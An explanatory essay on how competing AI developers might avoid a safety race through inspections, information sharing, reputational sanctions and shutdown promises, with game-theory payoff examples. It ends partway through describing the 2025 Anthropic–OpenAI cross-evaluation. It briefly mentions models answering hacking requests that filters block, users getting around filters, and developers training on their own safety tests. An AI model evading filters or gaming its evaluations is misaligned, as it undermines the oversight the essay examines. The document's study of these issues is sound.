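# Voluntary cooperation among AI developers: inspections, information sharing, public pressure and shutdown commitments

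## What is racing, and what could a voluntary industry body do about it?

Voluntary cooperation among AI developers means arrangements by which competing companies try to keep their systems safe when no law requires it. It matters most among frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It addresses racing, in which developers cut safety work to keep rivals from overtaking them. Each developer may do this while wishing that none did, so a promise by one company alone changes little, and people repeatedly propose joint promises.

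### What safety work costs

A frontier developer trains a model on huge amounts of text and other data, usually using many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and then trains it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. It sells access to the model and spends the income, along with a great deal of investors' money, on the next one. Staff also work on safety by testing the model for unwanted behaviour and for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network. They build filters and monitoring, and they protect the model from theft. Sometimes they find a problem serious enough to delay the launch.

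*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, describes what responsible development costs a company. The company pays for data curation, testing and research into the system's possible effects on society. It may have to accept a worse product, such as a self-driving car that is safer but slower because its speed is capped. It also forgoes revenue from products it decides not to build.

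The biggest drawback of testing is probably the time it takes. Engineers and chips used to test one model are unavailable to improve the next. A company that holds a model back for two months also gives its rivals two months to secure scarce chips, data and researchers, and to win customers who may then find it a nuisance to switch. How much the delay hurts the company depends on how fast its rivals are moving. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to ...* (2026) quotes David Robinson, until recently a leader on OpenAI's safety team, who puts the time between model generations at a matter of weeks. If he is right, a thorough round of tests can now make a developer miss an entire generation.

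### Why ordinary competition is different

Competition can reward safety. *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), OpenAI's plain-language companion to the paper, gives the example of a car without working brakes, which nobody would pay much for. Buyers who can tell safe products from unsafe ones pay more for the safe ones, and a company whose products hurt people damages its reputation and faces lawsuits. Drug companies are eager to be first to market, yet they generally do not race one another to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability law and the market together put more of the cost of a failure on the company that caused it.

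Those supports are weaker in AI. A buyer cannot look inside a language model and judge how safe it is. Developers cannot judge much better, since nobody can yet fully explain why a neural network produces what it does. An overconfident developer will spend too little on safety even without competition. Much of the harm would also fall on people who never bought the product, as faulty brakes injure pedestrians as well as drivers. A court cannot make a company pay more than it has, so a company that caused a large enough disaster would pay far less than the damage.

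Suppose two developers each plan eight weeks of testing before releasing similar models. One cuts its tests to two weeks to come out first. The other sees or merely suspects this and does the same. They release at about the same time, as they would have if both had kept to their plans, so neither gains a lead, but each model has had only a quarter of the planned testing. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by defecting. Price wars have the same structure, though the public benefits from those through lower prices. When companies compete by cutting safety, both they and the public are worse off.

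The argument assumes that coming first is worth a lot. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in many markets they have done better than the pioneers. They therefore present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has gone further. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's news digest, he argued in September 2026 that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace without coordination.

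His competitors seem less sure. In the same month, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) endorsed a call by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for the industry to slow down. Companies caught in a race they disliked would be likely to do this, but an endorsement doesn't commit them to anything, and a call for everyone to slow down also asks their rivals to. By the end of that month OpenAI had also cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns, as Fladgate notes. So a developer can hold back on its own. Whether it can keep doing so is harder to say, and depends on factors that researchers study with formal models of races.

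### What a voluntary body is

If part of the problem is that companies distrust each other, one remedy is to give them reasons for trust. OpenAI uses "cooperate" to mean that developers take proper precautions while still competing on everything else. They are more likely to do this if they are confident that their competitors will too. One way to provide that confidence is a voluntary industry body, which companies join by choice and whose rules have no legal force of their own. It can write standards, arrange tests, pass information between members and expel members. It has no power over companies that never joined and little over members that are willing to leave.

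A regulator does not have this weakness, because a company cannot escape legal duties by declining to sign up. Australia's government announced in November 2026 that it would legislate safety and security duties for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country, and propose a new regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists independent evaluation of models and rapid reporting of incidents among the duties, with "significant penalties" for companies that do not comply. There is no draft bill yet.

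A self-regulator backed by law falls between the two. The usual American example is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokerage firms. The industry funds it and it writes many of its own rules, but federal law requires most brokers that deal with the public to belong, a government agency supervises it, and it can fine brokers or bar them from the business. A private contract between two developers is stronger than membership of a voluntary body in one respect, because courts will enforce it, but it binds only those two and leaves a third developer free to race ahead.

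In late September 2026, six companies signed a 308-word safety accord at the White House with the president present, but the accord is not legally binding. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed with the administration to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring model safety by the end of the year. The companies also "will aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. These dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but they do not oblige it to act.

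One reason to accept a voluntary body, even though it is weaker than law, is that it may be quicker. AI is hard to regulate because developers know far more about their systems than governments do, the technology changes faster than statutes, and a company that dislikes one country's rules may be able to move to another. Askell and colleagues raised all three difficulties in 2019. Robinson argues in the Los Angeles Times that self-policing is "no substitute for hard law". A voluntary body may be quicker and still be no substitute for law, so it is useful to know how much one could do while the law is missing or unfinished.

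### Four things such a body could do

A voluntary industry body could arrange mutual inspections, in which rival developers agree to examine one another's models, safeguards or practices. For example, a member could let a competitor's testers examine its new model some weeks before launch and report what they find. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, proposed in September 2026 that competing laboratories test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate.

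A voluntary industry body could get its members to share safety discoveries, such as a new failure, a test or a working safeguard. Suppose a developer finds a prompt that gets its model to answer dangerous requests it would normally refuse. The developer would have to warn its competitors, whose models may well have the same weakness, even though it could have kept quiet and looked better than they did. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry body, signed an agreement on this kind of sharing.

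The third mechanism is social sanctions, which penalize a company through its reputation. The company might be criticized, lose staff and customers, or be excluded from the group. Sanctions only work if a company's promises are precise enough for others to tell when it has broken them. For example, a member might have to publish a list of the tests it will complete before every release, and the body would issue a public statement if it skipped one.

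Finally, members could make shutdown commitments, which are promises to halt the training, use or release of a system that proves unsafe or that a developer built outside the agreed rules. A member would have to switch off a model that customers are paying for, perhaps while a competitor's model stays on. Ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere, accepted something similar in November 2026 when they joined the "Paris call for AI safety and security", described in BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

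Inspection and information sharing change what developers know about the dangers and about each other. In the example of the two developers and their eight weeks of tests, inspection would address the cut that one made only on suspicion, but not the cut that the other made to win. To address the second, the body can use reputation and shutdown promises to make winning that way less attractive.

### The bodies so far

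- 2016: Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation in which companies, academics and civil-society groups work out guidance on the responsible use of AI.
- 2023: Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced the Frontier Model Forum in July, as CNN reported at the time, to develop best practices for safety, promote research into AI risks and share information with governments and civil society.
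- 2026: Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a new standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which appeared on 24 September.

OpenAI publicly confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on such a body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The details come from unnamed sources, including the tentative name, Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and a launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. FINRA is the model, but Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that nobody has yet set out what enforcement powers the body would have. No reliable report of a launch had appeared by early December 2026.

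The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing to a working example. Amazon and Meta have joined its four founders. Under the criteria on the Forum's *Membership* page, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, disclose its guidelines for evaluating and reducing their risks, and commit to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years. It must also have review processes that may delay or suspend a model's deployment. These are real conditions for joining, but the published criteria set no penalty for a member that later relaxes its reviews.

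The Frontier Model Forum also has a small budget. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts operating revenue at $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025, apart from a $12 million research fund that it now manages. That is enough to pay for working groups and technical reports, but not for much testing of frontier models. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whose July 2026 proposal led to the planned authority, wrote that funding "would need to be substantial" to attract good engineers and buy the computing power for large-scale tests.

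### Safety frameworks

Much of the Forum's written work concerns safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Most of what a voluntary body might check starts from these frameworks.

Under a typical framework, the developer names the kinds of harm that worry it most, usually biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and models that act on their own. It sets a threshold for each, such as the ability to give an untrained person serious help in making a pathogen. As its models improve, the developer tests them against these thresholds. If a model crosses one, or comes so close that the developer cannot rule it out, the framework requires safeguards such as stricter filters, tighter security and fewer users before the developer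 takes the model further.

In a framework, a developer decides in advance what it will do later, when a launch date puts it under pressure. The weakness is that the same company writes the framework, runs the tests, interprets the results and can amend the text, and a race puts pressure on each step. A common standard would at least let outsiders compare developers' thresholds, and the Frontier Model Forum points to an "emerging industry consensus" on a core threshold for biological risk. Even so, crossing that threshold means only that a model *may* require more assessment or stronger safeguards.

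### Three tests

Whether any of the four mechanisms works depends mostly on whether others can detect a breach, whether the offender faces consequences, and whether the developers who matter take part. A developer matters if it is close enough to the lead that others would have reason to follow if it cut corners. A mechanism can meet two of the three conditions and still fail. If inspectors catch a company skipping its tests and nothing happens to it, the others learn that skipping is safe. A stiff penalty deters no one if nobody can detect the breach. And a scheme with good inspectors and real penalties can still collapse if a strong developer stays outside and free-rides on the members' restraint.

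These questions can be applied to an actual pledge, the Paris call. The ten companies agreed to permit some independent testing of their models, give early warnings and report on their systems, so there is a fair chance that somebody would notice a breach, depending on how much testing they permit. A breach might not have consequences, since BetaKit finds it unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. Participation is a bigger weakness, because Google and Meta have not signed.

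Cohere also signed, although two months earlier its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times reported that he did not dispute that AI needs guardrails, but objected to who writes them and whose interests they protect. If the leading developers design a body among themselves, others may stay out for that reason, even if they have no objection to the safety rules.

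## When does it pay a developer to be careful if its rivals may not be?

In the earlier example, two developers each cut their tests from eight weeks to two, and both ended up worse off. Putting numbers on such a race shows how strong the incentive to rush is and how much a voluntary body would have to do to overcome it. The method comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

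### A worked example

Two developers are racing to release the next model. Each decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to be careful and complete its planned safety work or to be hasty and cut it. The winner gets a prize worth 100 and the loser gets nothing. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a hasty developer beats a careful one 90% of the time. A careful winner never causes an accident, but a hasty winner causes one 20% of the time. It then forfeits the prize and each developer loses 50, since an accident also hurts the business of the developer that lost the race. These numbers are illustrative.

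If both are careful, each has half a chance of winning 100, which is worth 50.

Now suppose both are hasty. The winner keeps the prize 80% of the time and loses 50 the other 20%, so winning is worth 80 − 10 = 70 on average. Losing is worth −10, because the winner's accidents hit the loser as well. Each developer is equally likely to win or lose, so each can expect 30, the average of 70 and −10.

If only one developer is hasty, it wins nine races in ten and has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 70 = 63. Its careful rival wins the other one in ten, which adds 10 to its expected payoff, but accidents in 18% of races (0.9 × 0.2) subtract 9, leaving it with 1.

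| Payoff to a developer that is... | if its rival is careful | if its rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| careful | 50 | 1 |
| hasty | 63 | 30 |

Rushing gives a developer a higher payoff whatever its rival does, by 13 if the rival is careful (63 against 50) and by 29 if the rival rushes (30 against 1). Both developers therefore rush and get 30 each, although they would get 50 each if both were careful, and the chance of an accident rises from zero to 20%. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Any remedy has to remove the advantage of rushing when the rival is careful, and preferably when the rival rushes as well.

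### How dangerous haste has to be

The order of the four payoffs makes this a prisoner's dilemma, and their exact size matters much less. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking), makes this point about its own payoff tables, but it denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. It concludes that racing is not in the racer's own interest, because racing raises various risks, makes opponents more likely to race too, and may bring smaller benefits than people think.

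Raising the accident rate in the example shows what this disagreement is about. If a hasty winner causes an accident 30% of the time instead of 20%, haste against a careful rival is worth 49.5, slightly less than the 50 from being careful. Haste is still better against a hasty rival, because a careful developer would lose most of the races and suffer from its rival's accidents anyway. Care becomes the better choice against any rival only when the accident rate passes about 73%. Between 30% and 73%, a developer should be careful if it expects its rival to be careful, and hasty if it doesn't. This is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while each could leave and catch a hare alone.

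So the kind of game depends on how dangerous the developers think rushing is, and they may disagree. Suppose one developer puts the accident rate at 5% and the other at 40%. The optimist will rush whatever its rival does. The pessimist would be careful if its rival were too, but if it knows what the optimist thinks, it will rush as well.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), finds the same three zones in a much richer model. Two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete stop to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no risk of disaster as long as the more capable company stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes further, there is a constant risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. The paper looks for equilibria, patterns of behaviour that neither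 company would gain by abandoning alone. If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the companies can settle into "pacing", which means developing only as fast as safety research does. In between, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the companies can get stuck in either.

The boundaries between these zones depend on g, the speed of safety research as a fraction of full development speed; α, the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits; and β, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Pacing becomes possible when the risk, expressed as an equivalent constant rate, reaches (1 − g)(α − β). Permanent racing stops being an equilibrium when the risk passes (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research at half of full speed, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves at 90% of full speed,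 they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because companies that match its pace give up less speed. The middle zone exists because each company's progress harms the other (β). In that zone, both companies would be better off slowing down together, but either would be worse off slowing down alone.

The model assumes that a disaster would put an end to both companies. A company that expects to survive an accident, even one that does great harm to other people, has less reason to hold back than the model suggests. Conversely, Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies that care about harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain.

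Public statements do not reveal which zone the real developers are in. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei agreed, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). Their answers are consistent with both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, since a developer in either game prefers 50 to 30. Only in a stag hunt would it still hold back once it was sure that the others had.

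### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues analysed a table like the one above and drew from it five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, by which they mean each developer's confidence that the other will be careful. The remaining four correspond to the entries in the table:

- shared upside: mutual care is worth more (the 50);
- low exposure: a developer loses less by being careful alone (the 1);
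- low advantage: a developer gains less by rushing past a careful rival (the 63);
- shared downside: mutual haste is worse for everyone (the 30).

Let q be the chance that the rival is careful. A careful developer can expect 50q + 1(1 − q), and a hasty one 63q + 30(1 − q). With these numbers, haste has the higher expected payoff for every value of q, even when the rival is certain to be careful. Trust alone therefore doesn't make care worthwhile in a prisoner's dilemma. It begins to matter once the payoffs change enough to turn the situation into a stag hunt.

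Trust between developers can build or collapse quickly. A developer that visibly trusts its rival more gives the rival a reason to do the same, and suspicion is returned in the same way. Askell and colleagues therefore see some value in forgiveness, because otherwise one misread action could start a spiral of distrust. They also expect cooperation to be harder when the leaders are close together, since a small cut in safety is then more likely to change who wins. In 2018, OpenAI tried to prevent such a close finish by promising that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead.

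The paper lists its simplifications. Real developers can be more or less careful, and can cut safety work unintentionally because they fail to foresee the consequences. Rivals may also be unsure whether a company is keeping to an agreement, and so may not know when to respond.

### Inspection and penalties

Suppose a voluntary body inspects both developers, catches a hasty one with probability p and imposes a penalty S on it. A hasty developer then loses pS on average. Two careful developers will stay careful if pS is greater than 13, which is what either would gain by being hasty while the other is careful. pS must be greater than 29 for care to be the better choice against a hasty rival too.

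If inspectors catch half of the hasty developers, the penalty must be at least 26 to protect mutual care and at least 58 to make care the best choice whatever rivals do. If they catch only one in ten, the penalties must be at least 130 and 290, which is more than the whole prize. A voluntary body could hardly collect that much, since the member would rather leave. A body that can impose only mild penalties therefore benefits greatly from better detection.

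When the expected penalty for haste, pS, is between 13 and 29, the developers are in a stag hunt, where each is better off being careful only if its rival is likely enough to be careful too. That likelihood must exceed (29 − pS)/16. A developer must therefore be about 88% sure of its rival when the expected penalty is 15, 56% sure when it is 20, and 25% sure when it is 25. Inspection can help by raising the expected penalty and, if inspectors report that a rival has done its safety work, by raising confidence in that rival.

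Only members face these penalties, so a company might prefer not to join. One possible solution is a conditional commitment, in which a developer promises to be careful as long as its rivals are too. Suppose two developers can each sign such a promise, with a penalty large enough that anyone who signs will keep it. If both sign, they are both careful and get 50 each. If either refuses, neither is bound, both rush, and they get 30 each. Neither developer can therefore gain by refusing. This works for two developers, but if a third refuses, either the other two are released from their promise or they keep it while the third races ahead.

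*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) examines such promises with evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread because others copy them. Developers can go their own way or enter a binding agreement to act safely, and peers or an institution sanction those who break it. The paper finds that this arrangement leads to good outcomes for society in every version of a short race that it considers. Punishing all risk-taking, even by developers who made no promise, can do harm as well as good.

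In an earlier model from the same line of work, *To regulate or not* (2019), developers race to complete a set number of steps. Safe developers bear an extra cost each round and complete one step per round, while unsafe ones skip the cost and move faster. If the goal is ten steps away and unsafe developers move twice as fast, they reach it after five rounds. In this model only the unsafe developer bears the risk of an accident, whereas in the worked example its rival also loses 50. The favourable result on voluntary promises also depends on somebody being able to detect and punish a broken promise, which is what a voluntary body finds hardest.

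### When there is another round

The example so far covers only one round. Real developers release one model after another, so a developer that rushes now may face a rival that rushes next time. Suppose each developer stays careful until the other rushes, and from then on always rushes. The developer that rushes first gains 13 in that round, but in every later round it gets 30 instead of 50, a loss of 20.

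How much those losses matter depends on the weight δ that a developer gives the next round compared with the present one. This weight reflects the developer's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. The future losses are worth 20δ/(1 − δ) today, which exceeds 13 if δ is greater than 13/33, or about 0.39. Two developers that give the next round half the weight of this one would therefore stay careful without any penalties.

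This threat fails if a single win ends the race. A developer whose new model gives it a lead nobody can overtake has no later round to fear, and the game is again the prisoner's dilemma from the table. It is nearly as bad if everyone can foresee which round will be the last. Both developers will rush in that round because nobody can punish them afterwards. That leaves nothing to threaten them with in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Askell and colleagues think that studying a single round makes cooperation look harder than it is, since a real race would involve many interactions. But they accept that very rapid progress in AI would make the race more like a single round.

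The threat also depends on the rival noticing haste in time. If a developer can rush for two rounds before its rival finds out, it collects the extra 13 twice, and the threat deters it only if δ exceeds the square root of 13/33, about 0.63.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study this delay for models that a company has built but not yet released. A company that breaks a pacing arrangement can develop at full speed in secret until it releases the result. By the time its rival reacts, the company has a lead the rival cannot close. When risk is low, even a very short delay between building a model and releasing it is too long for pacing to survive. When risk is moderate, pacing survives only if the delay is below a critical length, and when risk is high enough, pacing can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting in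 an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor who would have continuing, employee-like access and report on the company's progress.

They also work out when the threat of a race is enough to keep two companies pacing. It is enough if each company would earn more when both pace than when both race, provided the risk isn't so high that a company would obviously ruin itself by racing. In that case, its rival wouldn't believe the threat.

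### Sharing discoveries can help or hurt

A safety discovery can make cooperation easier or harder, depending on the discovery. Suppose the developers share a safeguard that halves the accident rate of a hasty winner, from 20% to 10%. This raises the value of winning hastily from 70 to 85, and the expected payoff for a hasty developer with a careful rival from 63 to 76.5. The temptation to rush past a careful rival roughly doubles, from 13 to 26.5.

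If the developers were going to rush anyway, the shared safeguard still helps, because it halves the number of accidents and raises each developer's payoff from 30 to 40. But suppose inspections with an expected penalty of 20 had been keeping both developers careful. With the safeguard in place, that penalty is too small to deter rushing. If both start to rush, the safeguard has made things worse, because the accident rate rises from zero to 10%.

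The result changes if the discovery makes careful work faster, for example by cutting a month-long test to a day. Suppose a hasty developer now beats a careful one only 60% of the time. Rushing against a careful rival is then worth 0.6 × 70 = 42, less than the 50 from being careful. Against a hasty rival, a careful developer can expect 40 from the races it wins, minus 6 for its rival's accidents. That total of 34 is more than the 30 from rushing. Being careful is now the better choice in both cases, so the dilemma disappears without penalties or trust.

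News of a danger that nobody has fixed can also give developers a reason to be careful. If a developer believed that haste leads to accidents 20% of the time, and a rival's tests show that the figure is closer to 40%, it moves from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, in which being careful is its best choice as long as its rivals are careful too.

A developer can also share information in exchange for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the leader in a dangerous technology shares some of its technical findings and the laggard agrees to stay out of one particular technology. The pact needs no outside enforcer as long as both sides do better by keeping it. When technological leadership brings large rewards, though, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small.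 A leader that is only slightly ahead presumably can't share much without risking its lead, and one that is far ahead may see little to gain from a deal.

### Shutting down a hasty winner

A shutdown commitment takes away the prize for a developer that wins by being hasty. Suppose a hasty winner's system has a chance x of being switched off before it earns money or causes an accident, leaving both developers with 0. Haste against a careful rival is then worth 63(1 − x), which is less than the 50 from staying careful once x passes 13/63, or about 21%. So even a fairly unreliable promise is enough to keep two careful developers careful.

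Developers are much harder to stop once both are rushing. If both continue, each gets 30(1 − x). A developer that switches to being careful gets 1 + 9x, because a shutdown protects it from its rival's accidents but gives it nothing else. Switching is better only when x exceeds 29/39, or about 74%.

The gap between the two figures narrows if a shutdown benefits the careful rival. If all the customers of the system that is shut down moved to the careful developer, it would collect the full prize of 100. Being careful against a hasty rival would then be worth 1 + 99x, and x would only have to exceed about 22%. A body that wants shutdown promises to work should therefore care about where the customers go and avoid schemes that make the careful developer stop too.

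Such a promise is also harder to keep after the race than to make before it, because a hasty developer that has won can expect 70 if it leaves its system on and nothing if it switches it off. The x in these calculations is therefore the chance that rivals assign to the winner switching its system off, either by choice or because somebody forces it to.

### When it is dangerous to know a rival's position

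*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) concludes that a race can become more dangerous as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. When µ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 teams don't mind who wins, and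 at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

The paper compares three situations. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team knows every team's capability. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ = 2.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
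|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses its precautions based on its lead over the second-place team. If the lead is wide, it can be completely safe and still win. If the lead is narrow, it cuts its precautions just enough that the second team would not find it worthwhile to overtake, so the danger comes from close races. A team that knows nothing about capabilities cannot tell whether the race is close. It has to weigh the slightly better chance of winning it gets by cutting precautions against the extra risk of disaster in every race it would have won anyway.

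In the model, when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for every team to know all teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own. With two teams, and with enmity (e) and the importance of skill (µ) both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if both teams know both capabilities and 78% if each knows only its own. The chance is lower still, at 50%, if neither team knows either capability.

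This isn't an argument against inspection, because the model is about knowing how capable a rival is, while an inspector checks how careful it is. In the model, the teams also can't make agreements, so there are no promises to verify. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could stop a race to the bottom, and warn that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need. Inspectors should therefore tell rivals whether a member did its safety work, but say as little as possible about how capable its unreleased AI model is. That will be difficult, because many safety tests measure what a model can do.

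In later models, information about rivals can reduce competition as well as intensify it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that compete to deploy a dangerous military technology and have to trade safety against performance. When the states learn about each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. A developer that has been cutting its tests because it fears a rival would benefit from learning that the rival is far behind. The paper also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning.

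In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), states can also wait to deploy a risky technology until they have learned how to make it safer. A laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader, or not very capable, does not use the technology unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is capable, it may use the technology while still behind. A voluntary body that includes only the leaders would therefore leave out a possible source of danger, a strong company just behind them that badly wants them to lose.

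*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, shows that whether two rival companies ever stop development can depend on how quickly each learns that the other has stopped. In the model, each company keeps developing until it decides to stop for good. Only further development creates risk, so once both have stopped they can keep earning money safely. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, both stop at or before a definite point, because a company that stops there knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too. If each learns of the other's decision slowly enough, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

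Each company may also suspect that its rival would never stop, whatever happens. They can still avoid disaster by stopping together on an agreed date, or one can go first and hope the other follows. Faster news about each other makes going first safer, since a reasonable rival will follow sooner. But it also makes it less risky to cheat on an agreed date by carrying on until the other company has visibly stopped, and if both do this, neither stops.

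The paper illustrates this with a race between two companies in which disaster strikes after one period on average, and each company sees only about an 8% chance that the other would ever stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive, the companies can still stop together. If it takes between roughly 0.6 and 2.3 periods, they always race to disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the news takes less than about 0.6 periods. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm if the companies barely trust each other.

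This looks inconsistent with *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which earlier disclosure only makes pacing easier. The two models differ in what a company can do after it has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin* it can never start again, so going first is risky. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* a company can slow down, watch its rival and speed up again if necessary, and neither company doubts that the other is rational. Most real pauses are reversible, which favours the more hopeful result of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, but real companies do have doubts about their rivals.

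### What people do in an experiment

All these models describe players who calculate or copy success. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and a higher immediate payoff, but each one added to the participant's own risk, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race was otherwise the same for every group.

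The maximum risk affected participants' choices, but attitudes to risk did not fully explain those choices. Participants also responded to their opponents' actions, the fear of falling behind, and how the race had begun. The paper interprets this with a simple model in which some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others adjust to their opponent. Under competitive pressure, the players who adjust can act unsafely even though they would have been safe against a safe opponent.

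The results can't show how often real developers would cut corners, because the participants were not companies with investors and an unsafe choice endangered only the person who made it. They do suggest that the first few rounds matter. A voluntary body has a better chance of keeping its members careful if they all complete their tests before the first release under the new rules than if it tries to restore good behaviour after one of them has rushed.

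## Can rival developers inspect one another's models?

Mild penalties keep developers careful only if cheating is likely to be detected. A rival's engineers have the skill to spot it, but what they find depends on what the developer lets them see.

### Five levels of access

Mutual inspection can range from sending questions to a rival's public chatbot to visiting its data centre. A useful example for comparing these levels of inspection is a model that will tell anyone who claims to be a security researcher how to break into a hospital's computer network.

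At the lowest level, a rival queries the released model as a paying customer would, usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. This can reveal any fault that an ordinary user might run into. But developers often add separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers, so if the hospital question gets no answer, the tester may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked it. The developer exposes little beyond what it already sells. The main worry is distillation, the use of a strong model's answers to train a cheaper one that imitates it.

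With the filters switched off, the tester sees what the model does by itself. The tester may find that the model readily answers the hospital question and that only a single filter blocks the answer. This matters because users find ways around filters, and a thief who stole the model would run it without them. But the test also gives a competitor a list of the model's weak points, along with unfiltered answers that could be dangerous if they leaked.

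A rival can also run either kind of test before release, when the developer still has time to fix any faults and no customers are at risk. But the rival then learns what the next product can do and roughly when it is coming. This information is commercially valuable, and in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, knowing competitors' capabilities can make a close race more dangerous.

Reviewing training records and internal use can show more than the model's behaviour does. Inspectors could learn whether the developer knew about the hospital fault, whether it completed the tests it had promised, and how its staff use models that nobody outside has seen. They could also check whether it trained the model on those tests, which would make good scores mean little. But the same records contain the data and methods that competitors would most like to copy.

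In the most intrusive inspection, inspectors check computing use by visiting data centres, counting the chips and comparing the work in progress with what the developer has declared. They might find a large training run that the developer had promised not to start, but they would learn nothing about the hospital fault. The developer exposes its capacity and plans, and possibly information about customers whose work runs on the same machines.

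### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2025

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tried cross-testing, the narrowest form of mutual inspection. Each ran its in-house safety tests on the other's released models, and they published separate reports on 27 August. They worked at the second level, using public APIs with some of the filters relaxed. OpenAI had slightly more access, because it could read and quote the reasoning that Claude, Anthropic's model, writes out before it answers, while Anthropic had to leave out tests that rely on such text.

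*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and ran the same tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the largest test, a version of Claude played the user and created difficult situations from 250 starting instructions. Another copy of Claude scored the transcripts, usually without being told which model had produced them. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

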